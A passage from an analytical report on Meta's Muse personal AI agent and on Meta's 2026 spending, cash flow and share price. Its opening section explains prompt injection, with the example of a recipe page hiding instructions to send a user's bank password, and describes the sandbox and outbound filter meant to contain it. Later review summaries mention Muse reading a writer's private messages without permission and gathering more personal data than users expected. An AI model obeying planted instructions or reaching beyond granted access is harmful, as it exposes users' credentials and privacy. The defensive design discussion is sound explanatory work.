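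Besides ordinary mistakes, the main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the AI model follows them as if they came from its user. Sheasha's team assumed when designing Muse that this would sometimes work, and tried to limit what a hijacked agent could do.

Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from the others on the same hardware, so nobody else's agent can reach it. Within that machine, Muse and all the tools it runs are in a sealed compartment, and the programs that protect passwords and check for attacks run outside it. An attacker who gained full control of the compartment would have only an unprivileged user's powers in the rest of the machine. Muse can use a stored password to log in to a site, but it never has access to the password itself.

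Everything Muse sends to the internet must pass through a separate program called Sentinel, which allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Muse cannot override the decision.

If the recipe page for the dinner party contained hidden text telling Muse to send the user's bank password to a stranger, Muse might try to comply, but it has no password to send, and the message would still have to get past Sentinel. The design gives weaker protection when an attacker misuses a permission the user has granted. If Muse is allowed to send email, an attacker could make it draft a plausible message to the wrong person, and stopping that message would depend on Sentinel's rules and on how closely the user reads it before approving.

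Meta also runs separate AI models that check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection. These are less dependable than the barriers because they can only estimate whether text contains an injection. The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* pointed out that Meta concedes prompt injection remains unsolved, and Sheasha wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

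This is all Meta's description of its own system, but the company offers to pay outsiders who find flaws in it. On launch day, Meta opened its bug bounty program to anyone, with rewards of up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

### Safeguards that depend on Meta's word

The barriers keep out strangers and other people's agents but not Meta, which says it can access a user's data when necessary to operate, secure or support the service. Some data also has to leave the virtual machine because the AI model runs elsewhere. Sheasha described this as "limited data" sent for inference and telemetry (technical reports on how the software is running).

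Meta promises not to share people's conversations with Muse, or the data on their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. It uses records of their interactions to train its models, after removing sensitive details, unless they opt out. Users have no way to check whether Meta honors that choice or keeps its promise about advertising. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported on the records that Muse builds of users and their contacts, which makes it more important to ask whether people should believe these promises.

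Meta said at launch that it would replace some of this trust with encryption before the end of 2026. In a version called Muse Confidential VM, only the user would hold the key to the virtual machine, so that "not even Meta can access it". That would be a large improvement, because the data's privacy would no longer depend on Meta's good behavior. To keep the data fully private, Meta also has to protect the text that the machine sends to the model.

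### What reviewers found

Reviewers tested Muse mainly on errands, and it completed most of them. Eli Tan of the New York Times had it order groceries, look up recipes and set fantasy football lineups, and called it "the most useful AI app I have ever used" (The Week's *Muse* (2026)). Muse also phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member number, answered a security question, waited on hold and, as instructed, transferred the call to Tan when a representative picked up. To enable these tasks, Tan had given Muse access to bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs, Ticketmaster, OpenTable and other services.

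Radochia, who writes for Android Authority, used Muse for a week. He collects vintage electronics and told Muse to search eBay twice a day for good deals. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. He then asked for only items that were in excellent condition or new in the box and available to buy at once, sorted by date, and after that "it worked perfectly". He estimated that this saved him half an hour a night. Muse also searched his Gmail for companies offering products to review and found an important message he had missed. These tasks and a news digest every couple of hours used about 6% of his free weekly allowance per day, or a little over 40% a week.

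Although his review was favorable, he still wasn't sure how comfortable he was with letting an AI buy things for him. That is awkward for Meta, which hopes to earn commissions.

Reece Rogers of Wired found Muse's ability to browse the web "genuinely impressive" but wondered whether it served more to collect his data than to help him. According to ClawBeat's account of his review, Muse made fewer errors than earlier agents, changed complicated orders on shopping sites and found local bargains on Facebook Marketplace. The German newsletter AInauten reports that The Verge's tester found that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, but that Muse gathered far more personal information on its own than the tester expected.

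TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* concluded that personal agents would probably change the world. Another TechRadar article, *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, cited the incident as a reason not to hand one's life over to an agent.

These reviews are good evidence that Muse can do the jobs its reviewers gave it and that beginners can use it. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve" after a few days. The reviews are weaker evidence that Muse is reliable. Technology journalists are better than most people at noticing and correcting a bad result, as Radochia did with his eBay search, and a week is too short to show how often an agent makes a serious mistake. An agent that got 99 errands in 100 right would probably look flawless in a review and still annoy a daily user several times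 a year.

### Connect, new models and Europe

On 23 September, at Connect, Meta's annual conference, Zuckerberg presented the Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device. It has a small touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent with one touch, according to Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), and people had the device by early December. The Charm lets people reach Muse without taking out a phone, but they have to carry a second object.

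In the same keynote, Zuckerberg announced the commission on purchases that he later described to investors, and he promised that Muse "will make you money". On launch day, Wang had said only that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Reece welcomed the idea, since a company that depends on advertising always wants more of people's attention, but thought it made privacy even more important.

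Meta has since released newer models. *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, introduced a model with Active Memory and Active Focus, which are meant to keep track of what matters to a person and keep working towards what they want. Those are the abilities a personal agent most needs. *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026), published on 8 December, introduced an improved version of Muse Ember, a new model built for efficiency. Efficiency matters a great deal to a company that gives an agent away. If Muse Ember can handle routine errands, Meta could save its most capable models for difficult ones and come closer to the tenfold gain that Zuckerberg wants.

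Muse also launched in Canada, then in the United Kingdom in late November and in the European Union on 7 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggested that Europeans use it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or find handmade gifts at Berlin's Christmas markets. The terms are close to the American ones. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Muse is for adults, runs on phones, on the web and in WhatsApp, and is free for most tasks. It still named Muse Spark as the model behind the agent. Local shopping and travel partners are due to follow, and Meta says its AI glasses will get Muse in the EU in the coming months.

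European users make three separate choices, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026): which of their accounts Muse can read, whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. Americans had similar controls from the start. Stopping Meta from training on conversations does not stop Muse from reading a user's inbox, though the two choices are easy to confuse.

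### Muse compared with the July description

At the launch, Zuckerberg said that Muse "understands your goals" and works around the clock "to get things done for you" (The National, 2026). He had told investors nearly the same thing in July, but then he said the agent would work "to achieve your goals". The newer wording is more modest and fits the product better.

| July description | What Muse offers | Evidence by early December 2026 |
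|---|---|---|
| Works 24/7 | Continues after the app closes, up to a weekly token limit | Good: Radochia's searches ran several times a day |
| Understands your goals | Turns a stated goal into a plan and remembers preferences | Mixed: it learned narrow preferences after correction, and reviews were too short to test long-term goals |
| Health | Connects to health data and adjusts training plans | Little beyond Meta's own description |
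| Personal finances | Connects to bank accounts, makes purchases and tries to lower bills | Good for shopping, thin for managing money |
| Running the home | Orders groceries and connects to smart home devices | Good for groceries |
| Hobbies | Searches for items and news on a schedule | Good |
| Career | Sorts work email and helps plan a new business | Some, for email |
| Relationships | Helps plan gatherings and remembers friends' diets | Very little |

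Muse best matches the description in working around the clock, the part that sounded most futuristic. This was fairly simple to provide because a program on a cloud computer can run at any hour. Muse also removes much of the difficulty that Zuckerberg described to Shmulik, since nobody has to open a terminal to set it up. When Muse got something wrong, Radochia corrected it in ordinary sentences.

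Understanding a person's goals is harder to provide and harder to test. Someone who wants to get fit may need a better training plan, or may need to be persuaded to leave a job with a two-hour commute. Muse can draft the plan, and Meta says Muse will adjust it as the person's life changes, but it would take months of use to find out whether the person gets fitter. For relationships, Meta's examples are mostly about arrangements, such as remembering who is vegetarian before sending invitations. That is useful to a host, but it is much less than helping someone be a better friend, one of the hopes in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter.

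## How Meta's free cash flow fell 91%

Meta's free cash flow fell because its capital expenditure grew much faster than the cash its business generated. The table uses the accounts Meta (2026) released on the day of the forecast.

| $ million | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Effect on free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 25,561 | 31,862 | +6,301 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | 16,538 | 30,116 | −13,578 |
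| Principal payments on finance leases | 474 | 962 | −488 |
| **Free cash flow** | **8,549** | **784** | **−7,765** |

Operating cash flow rose by a quarter, but capital expenditure (the sum of the two middle rows) rose 83% to $31.1 billion, which accounts for the entire fall in free cash flow. If capital expenditure had grown only as fast as operating cash flow, free cash flow would have been about $10.7 billion.

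Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $12.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026, when operating cash flow was slightly higher than in the second quarter. Capital expenditure rose 57% between the two quarters, from $19.8 billion to $31.1 billion.

Meta's free cash flow was a small difference between two large numbers, so the percentage fall depends heavily on when payments were made. If Meta had paid for $3 billion of servers in early July instead of late June, free cash flow would have been $3.8 billion and the fall would have been 56%. The exact figure of 91% therefore means little, but capital expenditure rose by $14 billion, which is too much for a few delayed payments to conceal.

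### Why profit fell less than cash

Meta's operating income, its profit before interest and tax, fell much less than its free cash flow. It dropped 8% to $18.8 billion, as revenue rose 28% to $60.8 billion and costs rose 55% to $42.0 billion. Research and development accounted for $8.7 billion of the $15.0 billion rise in costs. On the July call, Li attributed the growth in pay to technical hires, particularly AI specialists, and the growth in infrastructure costs to depreciation, data center operations and rented cloud capacity. Reality Labs lost about as much as a year earlier, so it did not cause the decline in operating income.

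The costs included $2.4 billion of legal charges and $1.2 billion of severance pay after Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May. Meta calculated that operating income would have risen 9% without these two costs. It is reasonable to exclude the severance as a one-off, but the legal charges are harder to exclude because Meta had a much larger one in the following quarter. With only the severance excluded, operating income fell by about 2%.

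Meta's net income fell by $2.5 billion while its operating cash flow rose by $6.3 billion. Much of the gap comes from costs that reduce profit without using cash. The cost of paying employees in shares rose from $4.8 billion to $7.7 billion, and depreciation also grew. Meta also paid less in income taxes, $1.5 billion compared with $5.1 billion. Its spending on data centers probably explains part of that drop, because US tax law now lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once.

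The 25% rise in operating cash flow is therefore a little less healthy than it looks. Issuing shares to employees reduces each existing shareholder's stake, and a company that deducts the whole cost of a server this year can't deduct it in later years.

Depreciation delays the effect of spending on profit. Suppose Meta buys $30 billion of equipment that will last five years. Its cash falls by $30 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $1.5 billion a quarter for 20 quarters. If it buys the same amount in the next quarter, the quarterly depreciation charge doubles to $3 billion. If it does so every quarter for five years, the charge reaches $30 billion and matches the spending.

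Meta is still near the start of that process. In the second quarter, depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as patents) came to $6.4 billion, about a fifth of capital expenditure. Buildings last much longer than five years, and companies start to depreciate a data center only when it is ready for use, so a half-built one does not yet reduce profit. The property and equipment on Meta's balance sheet grew by $49 billion in six months, to $226 billion, and Meta has yet to deduct most of that cost from its profits.

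If Meta held capital expenditure at the second quarter's level, depreciation would eventually rise by about $25 billion a quarter, which is more than its operating income in that quarter. Profits might still hold up, because at a growth rate of 28%, quarterly revenue would rise by as much within a year and a half, although Meta's other costs are growing too. But investors who judge the spending by current profits see only a small part of its cost.

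### Where the money came from

Meta's free cash flow does not include some of its regular payments. In the second quarter, Meta paid $1.4 billion in dividends and $4.3 billion in taxes related to employees' share awards, which together exceeded its free cash flow by about $4.9 billion.

Meta borrowed far more than it needed to cover the gap. It raised $24.9 billion of new long-term debt in the quarter, which took the total to $83.7 billion, from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025. Its cash and marketable securities therefore rose by $9 billion, to $90.3 billion, even though it generated little free cash flow. Meta was in no danger of running out of money, but its cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by only $6.6 billion, compared with $22.8 billion six months earlier.

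Meta also stopped buying back its own shares. It spent nothing on repurchases in the first half of 2026, compared with $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025, including $10.2 billion in the second quarter. Repurchases offset the new shares that employees receive. The average number of shares rose 1% over the year, so shareholders have begun to help fund the data centers through dilution, which free cash flow doesn't capture.

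In the year-earlier quarter, Meta had $8.5 billion of free cash flow but also spent $15.1 billion on stakes in private companies, which it does not deduct from free cash flow. It spent only $1.1 billion on such stakes in the second quarter of 2026.

Capital expenditure doesn't include everything Meta pays for compute. Meta has also been renting capacity from cloud companies because, Li said on the follow-up call, that is the quickest way to get more in 2026 and 2027. Cloud rent is an operating cost, so it reduces operating cash flow instead of adding to capital expenditure. Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank asked when Meta's own data centers would reduce its need for rented cloud capacity. Li gave no date and said much of the capacity Meta was building or leasing would arrive in later years.

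### The El Paso venture

On 28 July, the day before the call, Meta (2026) announced a venture with the investment manager BlackRock to develop a 1-gigawatt data center campus in El Paso, Texas. The first part should open in 2028. Funds managed by BlackRock will own 80% of the venture and Meta will own 20%.

The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections will cost about $14 billion, not including the servers. The two owners will each pay their share, and part of BlackRock's money will come from $12.5 billion of debt. Meta is contributing the land and the unfinished buildings, worth about $2.3 billion, and will get about $1 billion back so that the contributions match the 80/20 split.

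Meta will rent the whole campus and be its only occupant at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*, reported that the arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet. If Meta had built the campus alone, all $14 billion would have counted as capital expenditure during construction. Instead, BlackRock's funds cover about $11 billion, and Meta pays rent once it moves in. The deal therefore helps free cash flow during construction and reduces it later. It did not affect second-quarter free cash flow, because it had not closed by the end of July's earnings call.

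The leases run for four years, and Meta can extend them four times, for a total of 20 years. Li said partnerships like this one let Meta reconsider every four years how much compute it needs. In return, Meta has guaranteed part of the property's value. If certain conditions are met in the first 16 years, Meta must pay the difference between the property's value at that time and a threshold that starts at about $13 billion and declines over time.

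Suppose that Meta leaves after eight years and has to honor the guarantee, and that the threshold has dropped to $9 billion by then. If the campus is worth $6 billion, Meta pays $3 billion. If it is worth $10 billion, Meta pays nothing. (The $9 billion is invented, since the announcement does not include the schedule.)

On the follow-up call, Youssef Squali of Truist Securities asked how investors should think about these obligations, and mentioned a similar venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for a campus called Hyperion. Li replied that the arrangements give Meta flexibility and that the value of the guarantee falls over time. Both points are true, but the guarantee makes the flexibility less valuable. Meta would most want to leave if demand for compute had collapsed, which is also when the guarantee would cost the most, because a data center would be worth little to anybody else.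 The initial threshold is more than 90% of the cost of the campus. BlackRock's investors are taking some risk, particularly in the later years, but in the early years Meta keeps most of the risk that nobody wants the buildings.

Meta has more real flexibility over the servers, because if agents spread slowly it can put fewer of them into El Paso.

### The second half of 2026

In July, Meta expected capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion for the whole year, having raised the bottom of the range from $125 billion. Mark Mahaney of Evercore asked whether higher prices or faster building explained the increase. Li said only that Meta could see further ahead now that three more months of the year had passed.

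Meta had spent $50.9 billion in the first half, so the outlook left $79.1 billion to $94.1 billion for the second, or about $39.5 billion to $47 billion a quarter. Operating cash flow in the second quarter was $31.9 billion. If it stayed there, free cash flow would be about −$8 billion to −$15 billion a quarter. Based on the figures in the July release, free cash flow was likely to turn negative before the end of the year.

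Free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, but by less than calculated above. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) gave operating cash flow as $32.8 billion and capital expenditure as $34.9 billion. Operating cash flow was close to the assumed figure, but capital expenditure was at least $4.6 billion lower than assumed.

The lower figure reflects timing more than restraint, because Meta again raised the bottom of its full-year range, to $135 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter alone. The table shows this alongside the earlier quarters. Its figures for late 2025 come from Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2025) and full-year results (Meta, 2026).

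| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 25.6 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 |
| First quarter 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Fourth quarter 2026, implied by Meta's outlook | No forecast | 49.2 to 59.2 | No forecast |

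Even the low end of that range would be a 41% increase from the third quarter. Meta might miss it, but it raised its minimum with ten weeks of the year left, so it has probably already scheduled the deliveries. Holiday advertising usually makes the fourth quarter Meta's best for cash. If operating cash flow reached $40 billion, free cash flow would be about −$9 billion to −$19 billion for the quarter and about $2 billion to −$8 billion for the year, compared with $43.6 billion in 2025.

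Meta's free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion in the third quarter, even though net income rose from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion. Net income had been low a year earlier because of a large tax charge. Costs rose 68% and operating income fell 37%, to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Operating income fell because of a $10 billion charge for the settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, it would have been $22.9 billion, about 12% higher than a year earlier. Meta will pay the states over ten years, so it has yet to pay most of the settlement. A New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, about as much as it borrowed in the second quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

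Meta has not given a figure for 2027, but said it was still working on its budget and expected "to continue investing aggressively". Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, noted that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, so it was not close to financial trouble. That would cover a shortfall of $15 billion a quarter for more than a year without borrowing.

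Meta has nonetheless prepared to raise far more. Its board approved a new class of listed non-voting shares, available from January 2027, which Meta could sell without weakening Zuckerberg's control. According to EconoTimes, Meta's 21 October proxy statement to shareholders describes three scenarios that the board saw in May. Management told advisers that, under these scenarios, Meta might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from investors or lenders over the next several years, perhaps starting that autumn. For comparison, Meta's operating cash flow in 2025 was $115.8 billion.

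In July, Squali asked Li whether Meta would consider selling shares to pay for data centers. She said it had no plans to announce, that operating cash flow was the "primary pillar" of its financing, and that it would look at all the options for 2027. Her answer was consistent with what the board had seen, which was a scenario rather than a plan. But shareholders would have read the $784 million differently had they known how much money was under discussion.

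### Alphabet and Microsoft

Other large technology companies are spending on a similar scale. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital expenditure for 2026 at up to $205 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about $170 billion for Microsoft. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet's free cash flow below zero.

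Meta's position is riskier than Alphabet's or Microsoft's in one respect. Those companies run large cloud businesses, so outside customers already pay to use part of what they build. Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertising, and in July it was still deciding whether to rent out compute. On its own forecasts, its capital expenditure for 2026 will be more than half its revenue.

The companies are also competing for capital. Gerut reported that Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, a research business within S&P Global, expected capital expenditure on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC in October that demand for capital was much greater than supply. If he is right, Meta may have to pay a higher interest rate on its next $25 billion of debt than it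 did on the last.

### How much of the spending is for personal agents

Meta does not publish a figure for personal agents alone. Zuckerberg said in July that model training, the core business, and personal agents and other new products would together take a significant portion of Meta's compute, but he did not say how much each would take.

Even Meta's own accountants would struggle to divide the cost among its products, because the products share models as well as chips. They could split it by hours of use, revenue or number of users, and each method would give a different answer.

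Meta spent nothing on serving personal agents to customers in the second quarter, because Muse did not launch until September and only employees were using it. On the follow-up call, Li listed recommendations and advertising first among the uses for Meta's new capacity and placed agentic products "in the longer term".

Serving Muse was probably still a small expense in the autumn. Roughly 10 million people had set it up by late October. If each of them cost Meta $1 a day, which is only an assumption, the total would be about $0.9 billion a quarter, compared with Meta's total costs of $51.6 billion in the third quarter.

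Training is the larger uncertainty. Meta might not train such expensive models if it only wanted to choose better advertisements, so some of the training cost is attributable to Muse, the business agents and the other new products. But Meta would probably have bought most of its 2026 servers anyway, since Li said it was short of compute and expected to remain short for the foreseeable future. Personal agents matter more to the plans for 2028 and beyond, when Meta will need to know how many people use them before it fills buildings like those in El Paso.

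## How investors and analysts judged the forecast and the spending

Meta's shares closed at $585.61 on 29 July, shortly before the results came out, and at about $539 the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026) reported that the shares fell 7.95% on 30 July while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.7%. Meta's market value dropped by roughly $120 billion. The shares had already been falling for days, in what Semafor's *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny* (2026) called a "historic losing streak".

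Reports of the after-hours fall in Meta's shares on 29 July differ mainly because they describe different moments. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*, reported a 4.2% fall to $560.85, probably an early price. Rivkin's *Meta Platforms (META:NASDAQ)* put the low at about $529, down 9.6%, and a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, rounded the fall to 10%. The shares were still down more than 8% at 6:37 p.m. New York time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s AI bill swallows nearly all of its free cash flow* (2026). They ended the evening at $542, down 7.45%, according to INDmoney.

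TheWrap's *Investors Are Getting Fed Up With Meta's Pricey AI Bet* reported that Meta's shares fell as much as 12% during the call, but a low of about 10% is better supported. Few people trade after hours, so a small order can briefly produce an unusual price.

### Whether the forecast moved the price

Zuckerberg's pitch for agents probably did not cause the fall in Meta's shares, although the Irish Times paired the two in its headline, *Meta shares tumble as Mark Zuckerberg tries to sell his vision* (2026). Meta published its results before the 4:30 p.m. call, and the shares fell at once. *Meta shows how to lose almost 10% despite record sales* (2026), a note from the broker XTB, describes a drop of 5% that grew to 9% "a few minutes later". The note is marked 21:56 with no time zone. This is probably London time, or 4:56 p.m. in New York, because at 21:56 in Warsaw, where XTB is based, the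 New York market was still open.

Zuckerberg made the forecast in reply to the third analyst's question, after he and Li had read about 4,000 words of prepared remarks. At a normal speaking pace, he would have reached it a few minutes after 5 p.m. The shares had probably lost 9% by then, so the forecast could have contributed only to the last part of the fall. The shares recovered some of that later in the evening.

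Even the last part may have had other causes. Just before the forecast, Li declined to say what Meta would spend in 2027. Matt Maher, chief executive of the technology research firm M7 Innovations, said in UC Today's *Meta Q2 Results* that the early direction of the call made the market's response unsurprising, and he pointed to the moment when Zuckerberg began promoting his newspaper article. The forecast contained little that was new, since Zuckerberg had told investors in April that everyone in the world would want an agent.

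The results gave investors plenty of reason to sell. Meta earned $6.18 a share, while analysts had expected an average of $7.19 in FactSet's poll and $7.22 in LSEG's. The legal and severance charges together cost about $1.17 a share at Meta's 16% tax rate, so without them it would have earned about $7.35. But Meta cut the jobs in May, so some analysts had presumably already included the severance in their forecasts. Excluding only the legal charge, earnings would have been about $6.97 a share, slightly below the forecasts.

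A small miss does not usually make a company's shares fall 8%, and the market's reaction to Meta's April results suggests that spending mattered more. *Meta stock sinks 10% after earnings* (Invezz, 2026) reports that the shares fell 10% after the first-quarter results, even though earnings beat expectations. Meta had also raised its capital expenditure forecast that day. The investment bank Guggenheim cut its price target because it expected higher expenses, and BMO Capital cut its own because it doubted the return on AI investments. Zuckerberg talked about personal agents on both calls, so the April fall does not rule out an effect from them, but the analysts gave financial reasons for their cuts.

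Meta's share price is a poor test of the forecast. An investor could agree that billions of people will have agents by 2031 and still sell Meta's shares, expecting Google or OpenAI to supply the agents or nobody to make much profit from them. Most of the published criticism likewise concerned Meta's spending and what shareholders would get back, rather than the forecast itself.

### The sceptics' case

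The analysts' questions on the call suggest that investors were concerned about returns and financing. Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which product would first show a material return, and got no single answer. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs said investors kept asking his firm how Meta would divide its fundraising between debt and shares. Li told him that Meta was moving towards more debt and would consider further partnerships, but gave no proportions.

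Justin Post of Bank of America asked what lasting advantage Meta's AI laboratory was building. According to Meta's transcript, Zuckerberg cited user data and Meta's reach, and then spoke about running the team well and with "low drama". He conceded that this might not be "a clear mathematical explanation". At the end of the call he described the spending as "a big bet" and said that his "personal bet" was that those who invested would be rewarded. That description is honest, but it gives analysts no number to use in their models.

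Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan pointed out an apparent contradiction between other companies offering to rent Meta's compute and Meta renting compute from others. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit. Anmuth had been one of Meta's keenest supporters on Wall Street until 30 April, when he downgraded the shares from Overweight (roughly, buy) to Neutral and cut his target from $825 to $725, according to Circlo. The German news item *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026) reported that he cut the target again, to $640, after the July results.

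Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said Meta was "spending like a hyperscaler without a hyperscaler's business model" (The Express Tribune's *Meta's AI spending spree lays bare its compute dilemma* (2026)). Hyperscalers are companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run enormous data centers and rent much of the capacity to customers. Without that rental income, he argued, Meta has to rely on advertising to pay for all of its construction.

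Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, added that the personal agent, the most mysterious of Meta's planned businesses, did not exist yet. Investors had no users, prices or retention figures to value it by. Minda Smiley of the research firm Emarketer considered Meta "already a laggard" in AI. She doubted that it would find it easy to build trust in AI while people were accusing social media companies of harming children.

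Mike Proulx of Forrester, another research firm, said margins had been expanding in earlier quarters, but the spending was "harder to celebrate now that the costs are showing up". Meta's operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, fell to 31% from 43% a year earlier.

### Microsoft's rise the same evening

Microsoft reported its results on the same evening, but its shares rose. They gained between 2% and 4.4% in after-hours trading, depending on the report, and closed 15.5% higher on Thursday, their best day since 2008. Xinhua called it the largest one-day gain in market value by any company. Annual revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, had passed $100 billion for the first time.

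The comparison partly supports Gilbert. Microsoft's free cash flow had also fallen, by 23%, but investors accepted the drop because they could see customers paying for the data centers. The contrast also shows that investors had not turned against AI spending in general. Chipmakers rose strongly on the day Meta fell, with Micron up 18.4%.

But Microsoft and Meta differed in more than their cloud businesses. Newsday's *Microsoft's best day since 2008 leads US stocks* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that Microsoft's profit beat expectations and that it did not announce a big increase in planned AI investment. Meta's profit fell short of expectations, and it raised the bottom of its spending range. Alphabet is a better test of the cloud explanation because it has a large cloud business, yet investors sold its shares the week before, when it reported its first quarter of negative free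 cash flow. A cloud business evidently does not protect a company's shares when its free cash flow turns negative, and Meta's was close to doing so.

### The favorable case

The case for Meta starts with its advertising business, which was growing unusually fast for its size. Revenue rose 28%, slightly more than analysts expected. Zuckerberg said Meta's advertising sales were growing faster in dollars than any other company's. Luke Stillman of Madison and Wall, an advertising research firm, said the business "financing everything" was still performing well and remained his main focus.

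In the note *Meta*, analysts at the investment research company Morningstar called the after-hours fall an overreaction and kept their fair value estimate at $850 a share. They calculated that the operating margin was close to 37% without the one-time charges, and expected it to stay in the mid-to-high 30s for five years. The analysts described Meta's data centers as a "multi-use asset" while compute is scarce, because Meta could use them to improve its advertising or rent them to other AI laboratories. They expected Meta to pursue such rentals in 2027. They also noted that the midpoint of Meta's capital expenditure range had risen only from $135 billion to $137.5 billion.

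This is a good answer to the fear that Meta will be left with useless buildings, at least while the shortage lasts. It answers Gilbert less well, because the offers are not contracts. If AI companies' demand for compute fell, the rental price would drop at the same time as Meta's own need for the capacity.

Supporters could also argue that Meta can slow down, because it has put off buying chips for 2028 and beyond. This protects shareholders against a mistake that lasts for many years, but does little for anyone worried about 2026 and 2027, when Meta plans to add as much capacity as it can.

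Nicolas Cote-Colisson of HSBC raised his forecasts for Meta's capital expenditure to $176 billion in 2027 and $185 billion in 2028, Young and the Invested (2026) reported. He still recommended buying the shares. According to Barchart, he expected free cash flow of about negative $1 billion in both 2026 and 2027, a tiny shortfall for a company of Meta's size.

Like him, most brokers lowered their price targets (estimates of the share price in about a year) without changing their recommendations. The table's figure for Rosenblatt Securities comes from Garza (2026), *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Price Target Lowered to $883.00 at Rosenblatt Securities*, and the one for Truist comes from Walen (2026), *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Given New $770.00 Price Target at Truist Financial*.

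| Firm | Target before | Target after | Change | Gain implied from the 30 July close | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $725 | $640 | −12% | 19% | Neutral |
| Truist | $840 | $770 | −8% | 43% | Buy |
| HSBC | $905 | $830 | −8% | 54% | Buy |
| Rosenblatt | $1,015 | $883 | −13% | 64% | Buy |
| Morningstar (fair value) | $850 | $850 | None | 58% | Four stars out of five |

The brokers cut their targets by about as much as the shares fell, or slightly more, so even Anmuth, who was neutral, expected the price to rise. On 31 July, 39 of the 47 firms covering Meta rated it a buy or strong buy, eight rated it a hold and none recommended selling, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc. (NASDAQ:META) Given Consensus Recommendation of “Moderate Buy” by Brokerages* (Edgeman, 2026). Brokers seldom tell clients to sell the shares of a large company, so the ratings show less support than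 they seem to, and the target cuts are more informative.

Analysts barely changed their forecasts for 2026. Sharma and Kyal (2026), in *Meta postQ*, reported that analysts raised their revenue estimates for the year by 0.3% and their expense estimates by 2.5%. The article gives Meta's range for total expenses as its range for capital expenditure, so its figures may be unreliable. If analysts were expecting expenses close to Meta's outlook, 2.5% is about $4 billion, and the legal charge accounts for $2.4 billion of that. An 8% fall in the shares is hard to explain by one year's profit. Investors were more likely lowering their expectations for the years after 2026, when the equipment starts to reduce profits and nobody knows how much agents will earn.

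### After Muse

Meta's shares had risen to $746.61 by around late September, according to Google's stock page. That was 38% above the 30 July close and 27% above the price before the results. Of 44 analysts, 38 recommended buying the shares and six recommended holding them. Their average target was $796, only 6.6% above the share price. On 25 September, two days after Zuckerberg presented the Muse Charm, Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank repeated his buy rating and $820 target.

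Muse came out during the recovery and may well have helped, since it removed the objection that the product did not exist. But two prices almost two months apart are not enough to tell how much of the rise was due to Muse. The fall in July likewise does not show what investors thought of the forecast. Whatever caused the recovery, Morningstar's view that the shares had fallen too far looks right so far.

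The third-quarter results partly supported each side. Revenue was $64.6 billion, above both the range Meta had given in July and the $63.2 billion that analysts expected after the July results. The operating margin was 20%, but excluding the $10 billion charge for the settlement over teenagers' mental health, it was about 35%, at the lower end of what Morningstar had predicted.

Meta's free cash flow turned negative, as Roytburg had calculated in July that it would. Cote-Colisson's forecast of −$1 billion for the year could still prove right, but only if the fourth-quarter figure is about −$12 billion, which Meta's spending plans make plausible.

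By early December Meta had answered some of the July objections. It was selling an agent in North America and Europe and had a new division to sell AI to companies, though the division had yet to find most of its customers. But Meta still had not given investors a firm date for returns, only Zuckerberg's conditional statement that Muse could be highly profitable within several years. It also planned to keep investing aggressively in 2027, so any slowdown in spending was at least a year away.

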